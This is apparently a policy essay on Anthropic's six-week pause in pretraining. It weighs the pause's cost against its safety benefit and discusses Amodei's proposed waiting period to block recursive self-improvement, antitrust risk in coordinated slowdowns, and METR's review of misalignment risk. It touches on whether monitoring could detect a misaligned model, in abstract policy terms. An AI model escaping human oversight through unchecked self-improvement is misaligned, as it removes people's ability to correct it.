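Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. A company two months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose about 70 percent of its lead if all its work stopped for six weeks. But Anthropic's other research continued, and Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, the commercial cost may be much larger than the safety benefit, because customers could get the next model six weeks late while Anthropic's researchers lose very little time.

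Some people wondered whether the pause was real. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked if Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. METR's evaluators, who now work inside the company, could also help settle the question.

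A third reader pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, a delay by Anthropic would leave the gap between the two companies about the same as it was in the summer. The same reader thought the transfer of staff was a significant sacrifice in its own right. The transfer may also do more for safety than the delay, since 100 researchers can keep working on alignment after January.

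The timing makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 11 days before the announcement, the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. It therefore had plenty of money to cover a short delay, but it will have to explain future delays to public shareholders.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In April, for example, it withheld Mythos from the public when it could have sold access to many more customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

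The speed of Anthropic's own research is the strongest evidence that it has not been spending its lead on safety. In early November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers think much of the increase came from AI helping with the work. They studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, a period that includes Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

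The six-week delay was small compared with the estimated speedup. If Anthropic stopped all research for six weeks every year and otherwise kept up its new pace, it would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as it did the year before. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of a year, and Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. The estimate doesn't show that he was insincere, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down and the delay came after METR's data ended.

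Anthropic's delay therefore looks like a small, voluntary use of its lead. There is too little evidence to tell whether the company would give up a large part of that lead. If Anthropic delayed again in January because its security wasn't ready, while a competitor was about to overtake it, that would be much more convincing evidence.

### Slowing down together

A company gives up less if its competitors slow down at the same time. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, one of the main criticisms was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

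Amodei's more specific November proposal would require a company that builds a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait. He intends the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version itself.

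The wait would cost little today but more as AI improves. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast as the previous one did, and a company has to wait w days before using it. If the next model takes longer than that to build, the company loses

**w(1 − 1/k)**

days. With a 60-day wait, a new model that makes research 25 percent faster costs the company 12 days. One that makes it ten times faster costs 54. So the rule would have the largest effect when AI is speeding up research most, which is when people are most likely to need extra time.

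Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would gain, using the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. The uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Amodei's rule would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland supports the wait but would prefer to limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He wants the United States to pause that research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international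 slowdown.

Companies that agree to slow down without a law providing for it may violate American antitrust law, although each can generally choose on its own to hold back its products. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

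Public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement. METR's finding that Anthropic was still working at twice its earlier pace is also some evidence that there wasn't one. Still, the suit could discourage companies from even discussing how to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

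A company that wants to spend its lead on safety can slow down alone without legal risk, though it may lose first place. It takes a legal risk if it agrees with its competitors to slow down together. Legislation like Amodei's would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be following a law rather than an agreement with one another. It would also answer part of the criticism of the July letter, since a company that stops its own work can't legally arrange for the others to stop too.

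### What keeps the present risk low

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

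As a leader improves its models, it gradually loses the protection that their limited capabilities provide. If that protection would have lasted two more years at Anthropic's earlier pace, it would last one year at twice that pace, and the company would have half as long to develop safeguards that can replace it. Stopping all capability research for six weeks would add six weeks to that year. Lifland estimates that delaying only the pretraining would add two or three days.
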